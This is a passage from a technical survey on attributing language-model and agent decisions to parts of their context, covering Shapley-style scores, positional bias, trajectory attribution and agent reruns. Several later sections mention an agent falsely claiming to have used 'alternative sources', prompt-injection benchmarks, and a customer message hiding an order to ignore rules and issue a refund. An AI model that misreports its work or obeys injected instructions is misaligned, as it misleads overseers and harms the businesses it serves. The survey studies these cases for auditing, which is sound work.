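For transformers, the absolute version had a correlation of 0.96 with the true scores of all 16 players, compared with 0.76 for ordinary Shapley values. This gap is weak evidence that the absolute version is more accurate, because ordinary Shapley values have no place scores and the researchers filled them in as zeros. Even perfect presence scores, with zeros for the places, would have an average correlation of about 0.77 over the three tasks.

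Predictions about new failures are a better test of place scores. A version of BERT that classifies whether one sentence follows from another tends to accept that "The doctors visited the lawyers" implies "The lawyers visited the doctors". The presence scores totalled 1.01 in favour of accepting such pairs, while the place scores totalled only 0.60 against. Retraining on inverted sentences raised accuracy on these tests from 58% to 67%. But the presence scores had fallen to 0.36 while the place scores had hardly changed, which suggested that the model had learned to give shared words less weight but not to use their order. Lu and Datta then tested both models on pairs of identical sentences, where the answer is always yes. The original model got all of them right, but the retrained one scored 64%.

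The distinction between absolute and relative position also predicted a failure. In one type of sentence, models seemed to find the verb's subject partly by its absolute position. Adding one meaningless symbol, such as a punctuation mark, to the front of these sentences lowered the accuracy of four models by 4 to 14 points. In a similar type of sentence without this dependence, only one model lost accuracy, by 5 points. Like the empty line in the toy game, the added symbol affects the result mainly by moving everything else.

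### A matrix of span by place

*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) averages over orders but keeps the ablated slots in place. It rearranges the whole input, then replaces the ablated items in their new positions. Shuffling only the surviving items among their own slots would make the averaging uneven, because an item that survives alone could not move.

Let φᵢ(σ) be the Shapley value of span i when the full prompt has the order σ and placeholders fill the ablated slots. OrdShap's basic result is a matrix with a row for each span and a column for each place:

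γᵢℓ = the average of φᵢ(σ) over all orders σ that put span i at place ℓ

Two summary scores come from each row. The value score is the average over all places, and the position score is the slope of the straight line that best fits the row:

value score: γ̄ᵢ = (1/n) Σℓ γᵢℓ

position score: βᵢ = Σℓ (ℓ − ℓ̄)(γᵢℓ − γ̄ᵢ) / Σℓ (ℓ − ℓ̄)²

where ℓ̄ is the middle place. A positive slope means that the span raises the output more when it stands later.

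With a perfect placeholder, the toy game gives this matrix:

| Span | First place | Second place | Value score | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

The empty line now scores zero because adding it never moves the rule. The next table compares all four combinations of the two choices, with the empty line's score first and the rule's second:

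| | Gaps closed | Slots kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original order only | −0.2 and 0.8 | 0 and 0.6 |
| Average over both orders | −0.1 and 0.9 | 0 and 0.8 |

Keeping the slots fixed removes the error in the empty line's score, with or without averaging. With averaging, the rule's score measures how much the rule contributes in a typical place rather than in second place. An investigator who wants scores that don't depend on the layout therefore needs both fixed slots and averaging, and those scores will have every weakness of placeholders.

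Hill and colleagues prove that their value score is a Sanchez-Bergantiños value. This doesn't contradict the −0.1, because the two calculations assign different values to the same short sequence. The rule alone is worth 1 when gaps are closed, but 0.8 in OrdShap, which averages over the two slots the rule could occupy. The 1997 formula is sound, but its result depends on how the investigator turns a short sequence into a prompt.

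A serious weakness of the position score is that it can miss a common pattern in which language models use the middle of a prompt least. If a span scores 0.9 in first place, 0.5 in the middle and 0.9 in last place, the position score is zero because it measures only the slope. An investigator who expects this pattern should look at the whole row of scores.

### Algorithms and cost

For eight spans, an exact calculation would have to combine 256 subsets with 40,320 orders, so Hill and colleagues offer two approximations. The sampling algorithm takes each span in turn and draws L random orders of the full input. For each order it draws K random subsets, runs the model with and without the span, and adds the difference to the cell for the span's current place. (As printed, the algorithm divides every cell by the total number of draws, although only about one draw in n lands in a given cell.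 An implementer should divide by the number of draws in the cell.)

The least-squares algorithm skips the matrix and fits one equation to all the runs:

ŷ = b + Σ αᵢ + Σ (placeᵢ − ℓ̄) βᵢ

Both sums are over the spans kept in the run. Each αᵢ estimates a value score, and each βᵢ estimates a position score. The model is much like ContextCite's surrogate model, with an extra position term for each span. Each run helps estimate all the scores at once. With 20 spans, 50 subsets and 10 orders, the sampling algorithm needs about 20,000 runs and the least-squares algorithm needs about 500.

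KernelSHAP took 1.85 seconds per film review on DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, with sentences as the units. The least-squares algorithm took 55 seconds and the sampling algorithm 680 seconds. The same number of runs on a large model with a long context would take far longer.

### What the OrdShap experiments found

Hill and colleagues tested OrdShap on classifiers. DistilBERT judged whether film reviews were positive, and BERT models predicted from sequences of hospital events whether a patient would die or stay at least three days. In an artificial test with tokens whose values depended on their identity, their position or both, OrdShap, unlike the older methods, separated all seven kinds of token.

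To check the position scores, the researchers used them to move items towards the start or end, then measured the model's probability for its original prediction. On one of the mortality tasks, the average probability was 0.963, compared with 0.781 when they used random scores instead. On film reviews it was 0.883, compared with 0.870. This difference was small because sentence order evidently mattered little to the review classifier.

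The value scores had a small advantage at best. The researchers kept only the highest-scoring items, shuffled the input and measured how often the prediction stayed the same. On film reviews, OrdShap reached 0.866 and KernelSHAP 0.863, with standard errors of about 0.01. When they removed the highest-scoring items instead, KernelSHAP did slightly better.

Neither OrdShap's experiments nor those of Lu and Datta involved an agent. BERT and DistilBERT let every token attend to the text on both sides, so these results don't cover the effects of causal attention. They support the idea that one can measure value and position separately, but they don't show how large the position scores would be for an agent's tool outputs.

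### Using fewer orders

Rotating the spans puts each one in every position with n orders instead of all n! possible orders. For three documents A, B and C, the rotations are ABC, BCA and CAB. With eight spans, a full Shapley calculation with fixed slots would take at most 256 × 8 = 2,048 runs, and leave-one-out would take 9 × 8 = 72.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, use rotations when a model has to choose one of K listed options, such as which skill should handle a request. They average the logarithms of the probabilities and not the probabilities themselves. Suppose the logit of option i at place j is cᵢ + bⱼ, where cᵢ reflects the option's merit and bⱼ is a bonus for the place. In rotation t, the log-probability is

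log qₜ(i) = cᵢ + bⱼ − log Zₜ

where Zₜ makes the probabilities sum to one. Over all K rotations, each option receives every bonus once. The bonuses therefore add the same amount to every option, as do the Zₜ terms, and converting the averages back into probabilities leaves only the effect of the cᵢ.

For example, suppose option A would lead option B by 1 without any positional bonus, and whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 2. A's lead is 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, which gives it probabilities of 0.953 and 0.269. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.611. Averaging the logarithms restores the lead of 1 and gives 0.731, the probability A would have without the bonus.

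Position bonuses aren't purely additive in real models. Across eleven models and two tasks with 20 options, reversing the list changed the answer in about 33% of cases before averaging. After averaging over rotations, it still changed the answer in 13.8% of cases on one task and 18.3% on the other. Averaging raised accuracy by 7.2 and 5.9 points. On a task with two options, the rate necessarily fell to zero, because two rotations cover every possible order.

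Rotation also keeps most neighbours together. B directly follows A in two of the three rotations above, and A never directly follows B. If an agent misreads one record because of the record before it, most rotations will repeat the mistake. Zhang and colleagues suggest sorting the options by their text before rotating them, so that the same options produce the same prompts regardless of their original order. This would make the answer consistent, though the sorted list could still put a misleading pair together.

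Rotation cancels positional effects less completely for attribution. Suppose a span's score in a fixed slot is cᵢ + bⱼ, where cᵢ is the contribution of span i's content and bⱼ is the bonus from slot j. Rotation then gives each span a score of cᵢ + b̄, where b̄ is the average bonus. The ranking is correct, but a span with no information would still score b̄ instead of zero. The investigator would need to include such a span in the prompt to estimate b̄.

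Random orders may work as well as exactly balanced ones. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) studied models that grade a text by choosing from a list of described scores. Some models favoured the first score on the list and others the last. The study averaged grades over ten balanced orders, ten random orders or one order repeated ten times, and measured how well the averages agreed with human grades. The difference between balanced and random orders was indistinguishable from zero in 10 of 12 comparisons. Balanced orders beat the repeated order in 8 of 12, mostly for models with a strong bias. The models that benefited got about two thirds of the improvement from three orders and 85% from five.

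Those figures measure agreement over many texts, where errors in individual grades partly cancel, so a single attribution score needs more care. If a span's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 from one order to the next, the average of five random orders has a standard error of about 0.13. That is small enough for a score of 1.79 but not for one of 0.1. Using the same orders with and without the span avoids the extra noise of drawing separate orders for each case.

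Zhang and colleagues also reduce the number of runs by stopping once one option has a large enough lead. On one of their tasks, this took 10.6 of 18 rotations on average and almost always gave the same choice as the full set. Stopping early suits decisions better than attribution, because it can settle which option wins while leaving the size of its lead uncertain.

A few shuffles can also show whether averaging is worth the extra computation. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) checked this on prompts containing worked examples. The standard deviation across orders was about 11% of the average loss (the model's prediction error), so the study modelled only which examples were present, not their order. But a variation of that size can exceed the effect of one example in a long list. For tasks where order matters more, such as mathematical reasoning,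 the paper suggests fitting the surrogate to the order as well as the subset.

### The average is not the prompt

The main objection to permutation averaging is that it includes arrangements that never occurred. The shop's manager asked why the agent approved this refund. In the actual prompt, the rule came second and contributed 0.6, but the value score of 0.8 also averages in a prompt that the agent never read.

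In an example from Hill and colleagues, a player draws three hats, then a bag, then two right-hand gloves. A hat is worth 3 only if it comes after the bag, and gloves are worth something only as a matching pair. The actual sequence is worth 0, and ordinary Shapley values give every item 0. OrdShap's average includes orders in which some hats come after the bag. Working through the rules gives each hat a value score of 0.75 and the bag 2.25, a total of 4.5. These scores correctly describe what the items could contribute, but they don't explain the actual result of 0.

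The best reply is to report value and position separately. With fixed slots, the score in the actual order σ₀ splits into

φᵢ(σ₀) = γ̄ᵢ + [φᵢ(σ₀) − γ̄ᵢ]

For the rule, this is 0.6 = 0.8 − 0.2. The manager learns that the rule would usually contribute 0.8 and that the arrangement in this prompt reduced its contribution by 0.2. In longer prompts, the bracket also includes the effect of how the other spans were arranged, so it doesn't always isolate the effect of the span's own position. Even OrdShap's entry for a span's original position averages over all arrangements of the other spans.

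The split also helps match the score to the question. An auditor investigating one refund needs φᵢ(σ₀), which requires fixed slots but no shuffling. The value score suits questions about the agent's general behaviour and payments to publishers. In both cases the investigator should also report the spread across orders. A document that supports a refund in half the orders and opposes it equally strongly in the other half has a value score of zero, the same as an empty line.

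Another option is to search for the smallest rearrangement that changes the answer. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024), in *RAGE Against the Machine*, built an early tool that examined removals and reorderings separately. It searched for the smallest set of sources whose removal changed the answer. For reorderings, it ranked the possible orders by similarity to the original, using Kendall's tau, and tried them one by one until the answer changed.

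In the demonstration, Llama 2 7B was given documents that ranked three tennis players by different measures and asked to name the best player. It chose Roger Federer, and the removal results traced this answer to the first document, which ranked the players by match wins. In the reordering search, moving this document to second place changed the answer to Novak Djokovic. The tool doesn't score each source's value and position, and it may miss changes in probability that leave the answer the same. But it stays close to the user's prompt, and an explanation such as "this answer would change if the first two documents swapped places" is easy to understand.

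### When order carries meaning

Shuffling is legitimate only if it preserves the context's meaning. Search results often meet this condition. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) argues that retrieved sentences have no fixed order, and uses this to justify a pruning model that ignores order. In another of Rorseth and colleagues' examples, each document named the tennis player of the year for one year between 2010 and 2019, so shuffling the documents did not change the facts. The model counted Djokovic's five awards correctly in every sampled order.

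Suppose the shop's agent checks a parcel twice. The first tool output says "in transit" and the second says "delivered", with no times attached. If the outputs are swapped, the parcel appears to have gone back into transit after delivery. If the probability of a refund then changes, the change shouldn't be counted as position bias, because the agent is responding to a different sequence of events. The same problem arises with instructions such as "follow the last record" and phrases such as "the record below", because reordering can change which record they refer to.

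This problem also arises with the hospital records in the OrdShap experiments. In one case, the classifier was more likely to predict a long stay when a bedside glucose test came later in the sequence. The time of a test is a fact about the patient, so it may be reasonable for a classifier to use it. A large position score can therefore mean either that layout biases the model or that the model correctly uses the order of events. OrdShap measures the size of the effect in both cases, but someone who knows the data has to decide which explanation applies.

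Hill and colleagues also describe a version for records that fall into groups, such as hospital visits. It ignores the order of events within a visit and scores only which visit an event belongs to. This makes the matrix smaller, but the method still moves events between visits. To preserve the visits, an investigator would have to shuffle events only within each one. Similarly, if a prompt consists of a system prompt, three search results and a request, shuffling only the search results gives six orders instead of 120.

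### Restricting the joining order

Asymmetric Shapley values look like another way to respect sequence. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, replace the equal average over joining orders with a weighted one:

φᵢ = Σ_π w(π) [v(spans up to and including i) − v(spans before i)]

where π is a joining order and the weights w(π) sum to one. This gives up the symmetry axiom but keeps the other three. If one feature causes another, the investigator can allow only the orders in which the cause joins first, so that the cause gets credit for whatever it reveals about its effects. The reverse choice favours immediate causes.

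The choice of orderings can change the results considerably. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value. But when age, sex, native country and race were always added before features such as marital status and education, sex had the largest value, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy.

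However, v still takes a set of spans, so these weights control only which spans join first, not how the text is arranged in the prompt. In the toy game with gaps closed, the empty line gets the correct score of 0 when it joins first, but only because this game's bias depends on distance from the start. If the rule came first in the prompt and worked best directly before the question, the line would score −0.4 even though the spans joined in the order of the text.

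*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach by combining strict rules about which players must join before others with adjustable weights for individual players. It samples the permitted joining orders by repeatedly swapping adjacent players. Its value function also takes a set as input, so the method does not solve the prompt-order problem.

The same kind of rule could be more useful for the prompt itself. An investigator could list which spans must stay before which others, sample only the prompt orders that obey the list, and keep the ablated slots in place. This would leave plenty of orders to average over in a prompt with many search results, but only the original order in a record of events where each step depends on the one before.

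## Attributing one agent action to its history

When the shop's manager asks why the agent issued a refund, the investigator often has to score a record of the agent's work, which lists messages, tool calls, results and notes in the order they occurred. She holds the refund fixed and looks for the earlier entries that made it likely. She can use the same scores as for a list of documents, but she can't remove or move entries as freely, and important facts tend to appear more than once.

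The order of events in a history is itself information. Suppose an agent reads an account balance of $500, pays a $300 bill and reads the balance again, which is now $200. If the investigator swaps the two readings, the agent seems to pay $300 from an account that holds $200. If she deletes the payment, the balance falls for no visible reason. As with the swapped parcel updates, any change in the agent's next action would reflect different events rather than position bias.

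### Limits set by the message format

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a guide for Claude developers, states that a tool result must directly follow its call and that requests that break this rule fail. To delete a result, the investigator therefore has to delete its call too, which also removes the evidence that the agent looked something up. With an open model, no server enforces the rule, so she could keep the call, but histories with a call and no result are probably rare in the model's training data.

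A span's place also includes its role, which is whether it comes from the operator, the user or a tool. According to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use*, Claude is trained to treat instructions inside tool results as potentially untrusted. Moving a sentence from the customer's message into a tool result would therefore change its authority as well as its position.

Editing the history is more restricted with recent Claude models, which write their reasoning in thinking blocks that the developer's software sends back with each later request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a block is valid only if everything before it stays the same. If the investigator edits a tool result in the middle of the history, the request either fails or goes ahead without the thinking blocks that came after the edit. In the second case, she measures the combined effect of changing the result and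 removing the later reasoning.

The saved history may also differ from what the agent read. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears the oldest tool results from a long conversation and leaves placeholder text, while the developer's software keeps the full record. An auditor who scores the full record could attribute an action to a result that was no longer in the context when the agent acted. She has to reconstruct the context for that action before scoring it.

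### One refund, three ablations

Suppose the shop's agent now looks up the tracking record itself. Its history before the refund has five parts:

| Part | Tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 200 | The rule allowing refunds for parcels more than ten days late |
| Request | 40 | A question about order 4417 |
| Tool call | 20 | A lookup of the tracking record |
| Tool result | 150 | The parcel is 12 days late |
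| Note | 30 | The agent's comment that the parcel is 12 days late and qualifies |

The investigator wants to know how much the tracking record contributed. The probabilities below are invented, but they illustrate a common problem:

| Ablation | Probability of the refund | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | |
| Delete the call and the result | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Put a placeholder in the result field | 0.85 | 0.11 |
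| Mask the result | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Put placeholders in the result and the note | 0.10 | 2.25 |

Deletion brings the system prompt and the request 170 tokens closer to the refund. It also leaves a strange history in which the agent reads a question and immediately states a delay it had no visible way of knowing about.

Replacing the text in the result field with a placeholder of equal length keeps the call, the roles and all the positions. However, the note then mentions a delay that no longer appears in the result, and the model may react to the mismatch. An error message such as "not executed" would fit the format but could prompt another lookup, as could any other explicit sign that content is missing.

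Even if a mask covers every later token and layer, the model can still read the words "12 days late" in the note.

All three scores are close to zero, even though the delay is the reason for the refund, because each ablation leaves the copy of the fact in the note. Putting a placeholder in the note alone might lower the probability to 0.80, for a score of 0.17. The two separate placeholder scores add up to 0.28, while the score is 2.25 when the investigator removes both copies.

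Such relays are common in agents' histories. In more than 95% of cases in the benchmark of audit queries by Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, several intermediate steps carry the relevant information from its source towards the action. An investigator who searches for "12" can find exact copies but would miss paraphrases such as "nearly two weeks".

Removing both copies tests whether the refund depended on the delay, but doesn't show which copy the agent read. It also removes the agent's conclusion that the parcel qualifies, so 2.25 is too high if the conclusion had an effect of its own. Replacing only the words "12 days late" would leave the conclusion without its reason. The investigator wants the note the agent would have written without the record, and no edit to the old text can supply it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removal because it gives the system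 unfamiliar input. It samples steps again instead, so its results describe new runs rather than the original one.

### Adding components in time order

Qian and colleagues avoid the problem of later copies by building the history up instead of cutting pieces out. They split it into components C₁, C₂ and so on, each of which is one observation or one action. They show the model the first component, then the first two, and so on, and each time measure the log-probability of the action the agent eventually took:

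ψᵢ = log p(action | C₁, …, Cᵢ)

gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

The gain gᵢ is the component's score. In the refund example, with the call and its result treated as one component, the figures might be:

| Last component shown | Probability of the refund | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.01 | |
| Request | 0.04 | 1.39 |
| Lookup | 0.60 | 2.71 |
| Note | 0.95 | 0.46 |

The lookup scores 2.71, compared with 0.05 under deletion, because the note doesn't exist yet when the model first reads the record. No text is removed, so the earlier text keeps its position numbers. The method amounts to a Shapley calculation that adds events in only one order, the order in which they happened.

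However, the refund command changes position as components are added. It always comes directly after the newest component, so each component is scored when it is closest to the command. In a history of 60 steps, the score of step 3 measures its effect on the command as if the agent had issued it at step 4, although the agent acted more than 50 steps later. If a model favours recent text, each new component gains from being the most recent and moves all the earlier ones further from the command. An empty component could therefore score below zero because it moves the refund rule away from the command.

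The context also grows from one score to the next, so an early component may be scored alongside 200 tokens of other text and a late one alongside 20,000. Early gains can also be very large because the action starts out so improbable. For instance, the first mention of order 4417 lets the model copy a number it could otherwise only guess.

Two further weaknesses are unrelated to position. When two components matter only in combination, the later one gets the credit, so the tracking record is credited with the joint effect of itself and the ten-day rule. The investigator also can't calculate a gain for the first component without measuring the action's probability with an empty context. In many agents, that component is the system prompt, which contains the operator's policy.

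Splitting calls from results creates another difficulty, because some partial histories then end with a call that has no result yet. The agent would not normally act at that point. Adding the result makes it the agent's turn again, and this alone may account for part of the gain credited to the result.

A placeholder could correct for most of this. At each step, the investigator would compare the history ending in Cᵢ with the same history ending in neutral text of the same length and role. Distances would then be the same in both versions, so the difference between them would reflect the component's content, along with any effect of the neutral text. This would need one extra run per component, and it would still measure influence on an immediate action rather than on the later one.

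### From components to sentences

After finding the components with the largest gains, Qian and colleagues score the sentences inside them. They cut off the history after the chosen component and add two measures. Drop is the sentence's leave-one-out score within this shortened history. Hold is the log-probability given the sentence alone, minus the log-probability given the whole shortened history. The shortened history appears once with each sign, so it cancels:

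Drop + Hold = log p(action | sentence alone) − log p(action | history without the sentence)

The first term places each sentence directly before the action, which removes differences in their original positions. But the context is then a single sentence, which is very different from what the agent read. The term also favours sentences that share words with the action. For example, one of the paper's agents reads a memo to find a safe's new combination, and the line stating the combination can make the answer likely by itself. The ten-day refund rule would score lower, because on its own it mentions no order or delay. The second term is an ordinary deletion, in which the remaining text closes up to fill the gap.

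The study covers eight histories, which Llama-3.1-70B both produced and scored. Four show normal behaviour and four show hidden problems. In one history with a hidden problem, an agent fails to find a report, claims to have used "alternative sources" and writes a training manual. The user's request gets the highest score, above all the search results, which suggests that the agent built the manual from details in the request.

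In another case, a user tells a fitness agent about a knee injury, and the agent replies that it will switch to safer exercises. When the user later asks to train legs again, the agent recommends low-impact exercises. The highest-scoring component is the agent's earlier reply, not the user's report of the injury. So even when components are scored in time order, a later step can score higher than the first mention of a fact if it turns the fact into a plan that resembles the action.

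In 93.75% of cases, the highest sentence score went to a sentence that the human annotators had marked, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages match 15 and 13 successes out of 16, so the advantage may rest on two components. All the methods received components that the time-order scores had already selected, so the comparison doesn't test that selection.

### A benchmark of 1,351 trajectories

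*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* tests component selection on a much larger scale. Its trajectories come from AgentDojo, which exposes agents to instructions hidden in outside data, and from two parts of another security benchmark, Agent3Sigma. The actions to explain are 409 steps that serve the user's task, 532 unsafe actions and 410 refusals. Each tool call and its result form a single component, and the longest history has 97 components.

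For each action, a language model identified one primary cause among the earlier components. For some unsafe actions it also marked an attack chain, through which the harmful influence spread, and an execution chain, through which the agent carried out the action. A program checked that the labels were in a possible order, a model reviewed their meaning, and people verified them. According to the paper, some histories have other plausible explanations. Like the annotations in Qian and colleagues' study, the labels record a reader's judgement, which may not match what caused the action.

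The benchmark compares two methods. The incremental method uses the gain gᵢ from above. Leave-one-out averages its score over the tokens of the target action y:

sᵢ = (1/|y|) Σₜ [log p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, τ) − log p(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, τ without cᵢ)]

where τ is the history before the action and cᵢ is the component. The table shows how often each method ranked the primary cause first, in per cent. "Adjacent" means that the cause came directly before the action. The adjacent and distant figures in the last row combine the rows above.

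| Action | Incremental: all | Adjacent | Distant | Leave-one-out: all | Adjacent | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the task | 62.1 | 100 | 46.9 | 37.2 | 100 | 12.0 |
| Unsafe | 34.1 | 41.3 | 30.1 | 54.1 | 85.2 | 36.8 |
| Refusal | 15.4 | 18.0 | 12.7 | 69.7 | 94.6 | 44.6 |
| All | 36.9 | 45.4 | 31.7 | 53.7 | 92.4 | 30.1 |

Leave-one-out does better overall than the incremental method, but only because it does better when the cause is adjacent to the action. When at least one other component separates them, the two methods do about equally well. The cause was adjacent in 511 of the 1,349 trajectories tested, so always choosing the last component would be right 37.9% of the time. This is slightly better than the incremental method, which needs one model run per component.

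Leave-one-out's results are consistent with a bias toward recent components. Deleting the last component changes the text directly before the action and may put two messages from the same party next to each other. Either change could lower the action's probability regardless of what the component said. But distant causes are also harder to find because there are more candidates and more chances for a later step to copy the fact. Copying is a likely reason for the 12% on task-serving actions, where the cause is usually the user's request and the agent's later steps repeat parts of it. To separate these explanations, researchers could count how often leave-one-out ranks the last component first when it isn't the cause.

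The chains show a similar pattern. Leave-one-out's three highest-ranked components included 64% to 90% of the steps in the execution chains, depending on the source of the trajectories, but only 21% to 29% of the steps in the attack chains. The incremental method recovered more of the attack chains' steps in both parts of Agent3Sigma (47% and 63%) but none in AgentDojo, where only 30 trajectories had an attack chain.

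Neither Qian and colleagues nor the benchmark controls for position. Neither compares deleting a component with masking it or replacing it with a placeholder, scores an empty component, or tests a second arrangement. Their results show how often the scores match human or model-assisted labels, but not how much of any score comes from rearranged text.

### Tracing visible sources instead of causes

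Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues instead aim to answer an auditor's specific question, such as which policy governed a cancellation. Their system returns the step where the relevant information first took effect and the later steps that carried it forward. They describe this as a trace through the visible history, distinct from the causes inside the acting model.

Their method leaves the history intact. A small open model reads it and then a choice between the agent's real action and an alternative that lacks the feature in question, for example one that doesn't commit to a particular postcode. The system calculates how sensitive the model's preference is to each token of the history. It then increases the weight of tokens related to the auditor's question:

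wᵢ = aᵢ exp(Rᵢ / τ)

Here aᵢ is the token's sensitivity, Rᵢ is its similarity to the question, and τ sets how much that similarity counts. Because a model may be biased toward the first option, the researchers present the options in both orders and average the results. This controls for the order of the two options but not for the positions of steps in the history.

They compared this method with three others, none of which receives the auditor's question. The table shows how often each ranked the correct source first, in per cent:

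| Small model | ContextCite | Leave-one-out | Time order | Question-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 42.4 | 45.2 | 25.9 | 37.8 |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 37.6 | 32.5 | 0.1 | 57.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36.9 | 34.3 | 6.5 | 53.5 |

With Granite, time-order scoring almost never ranked the source first but ranked it in the top three 41.9% of the time. The step ranked above it may have been an early message that scored high because it gave the model its first useful context, which would be an effect of the context growing longer.

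The full system combines all three small models and uses a fourth to choose between their answers when these differ. It found the right source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models tested. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (61.2% to 67.8% and 57.3% to 63.6%). The system did better than Claude on questions about which policy governed an action (85.9% against 54.3%) but worse on questions about where a parameter came from (36.5% against 67.7%).

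In 73.3% of the errors on parameters, the system chose a later copy of the right information. In one case, a customer asked the agent to find a new address in old orders. The postcode 77242 first appeared in a tool result at step 12, and the agent used it to update an order at step 17 and the customer's account at step 18. The system attributed the postcode in the account update to step 17 rather than step 12. The researchers point out that neither of their signals represents when information first appeared. A preference for later text, which Sun and colleagues found in another gradient method, could also contribute, but the experiment doesn't test this.

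Step 12 is the correct answer for an auditor who wants to know where a number came from, even if the model copied it from step 17. Step 17 could be the better answer if the auditor wants to know which text the model used, but benchmarks with one correct source per question can't settle which text that was.

### Controls that fit a trajectory

The most widely usable control is to keep the tool call and its identifier and replace only the text in the result field, ideally trying several neutral texts of the same length. On Claude models with preserved thinking, this works best for the last result before the action, because no saved reasoning comes after it. For older results, Anthropic's clearing feature leaves later thinking blocks valid. It removes the oldest results first, but developers can exempt tools by name, so an investigator could sometimes clear one early result and keep the rest.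 The investigator would still have to account for any copies of that result in the later reasoning.

Removing a whole tool, as AgentSHAP does, is a broader intervention. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) points out that a tool may be the agent's only access to the state of its environment, so removing it also hides information that other steps depend on.

With an open model, the investigator can mask a result and leave the markers around it visible, so the history still contains a complete pair. She can also mask known copies of the result without inventing replacement text for the agent's notes. Masking a long result is still risky because it leaves a large gap in the position numbers.

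Reordering is usually safe only among results the agent requested at the same time. In Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the results of simultaneous calls go back together in one message, each matched to its call by an identifier, and the developer may run the calls in any order. If an agent checks the stock of three warehouses at once, the investigator can score the results in all six orders. The calls must also be independent. If one reserves a coat and another counts the remaining coats, the count depends on which ran first, and the swapped results could again describe events that never happened.

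## Removing a step and running the agent again

Scoring a recorded action can show that a step made the refund more probable, but it can't show what the agent would have done without that step. To find out, the investigator alters the step and lets the agent continue from there. The agent may then look up other records, write different notes or stop sooner, so altering one step can change the length, content and order of every later context.

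Suppose the shop's agent fetches the order record, then the tracking record, writes a note and issues the refund. The investigator deletes the order lookup and its result, 320 tokens in all, and lets the agent carry on. This can affect the refund in three ways. First, the agent can no longer read the order record directly when it decides on the refund. Second, it may make different decisions along the way, such as writing a different note, which then influence the refund. Third, it makes every later decision from a shorter history, with different steps next to each other.

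Reruns under four conditions can roughly separate these effects. The refund rates here are invented:

| Order record | Later steps before the refund | Refund rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept as recorded | 90% |
| Placeholder of equal length | Kept as recorded | 80% |
| Placeholder of equal length | Agent decides again | 50% |
| Deleted, gap closed | Agent decides again | 65% |

The direct effect is a drop of 10 points, the effect through later decisions is a drop of 30, and the effect of the changed arrangement is a rise of 15. An investigator who ran only the first and last conditions would see a drop of 25 points and couldn't tell how much each effect contributed. This breakdown assumes that the placeholder has no effect of its own, and that rerunning the later steps of the unaltered history would also give 90%. Even if both assumptions hold, the last two effects overlap, because different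 later steps also have different lengths.

A new run can diverge from the original very quickly. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the action that a web agent had chosen at its first step from the list of available actions and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28.1% of pairs. The pages it had reached in the two runs had a word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some divergence was inevitable, since removing the chosen action pushes the agent towards a different first move, but any comparison of later steps was between different situations.

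Small changes can also add up. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, prove a limit on how far two versions of a run can drift apart. Let εₜ be the largest amount by which an edit can change the probability of any set of actions at step t. The same measure for the whole run, known as total variation distance, is then at most

1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_K)

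where K is the number of steps. If each of 20 steps changes by at most 0.05, the limit is 0.64. A positional shift that hardly matters at any single step could therefore change many complete runs, although the formula gives the worst case and not the expected one.

### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent much like the shop's. A customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, makes the payment and sends the customer a polite reply. The call that issues the refund only carries out a decision made one step earlier, so a developer who blamed the call would fix the wrong thing.

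Shah's tool intervenes at one step and then lets the agent continue. It offers five interventions:

- Draw the agent's action again from the same model and context.
- Force a particular action.
- Replace the result that a tool returned.
- Edit the history.
- Switch to another model from that step onwards.

The tool computes attribution scores by redrawing earlier steps, not by editing the history to delete them. For each step, it keeps everything before the step, redraws the step and runs the rest of the task many times. The step's effect is the share of bad outcomes in these reruns minus the outcome of the original run, which counts as 1 if it was bad and 0 otherwise.

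Redrawing a step also redraws every random step after it, which can make an irrelevant step appear to matter. Suppose a run consists of an irrelevant lookup, a decision that wrongly favours a refund 30% of the time, and a call that always carries out the decision. The original run ended in a wrong refund. Redrawing the decision lowers the share of wrong refunds from 100% to 30%. Redrawing the lookup does the same, because the agent then makes its decision again. The lookup and the decision therefore both have an effect of −0.7, and the call has an effect of 0.

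Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, that step is the decision. Choosing again at a later step no longer keeps the run from failing. In a simulation with three steps, the rule correctly selected the middle one.

The step that the rule selects can depend on the number of reruns. If the call failed to carry out the decision 5% of the time, the call would have an effect of −0.05. The rule would select the call if there were enough reruns to distinguish this effect from zero, and the decision if there weren't.

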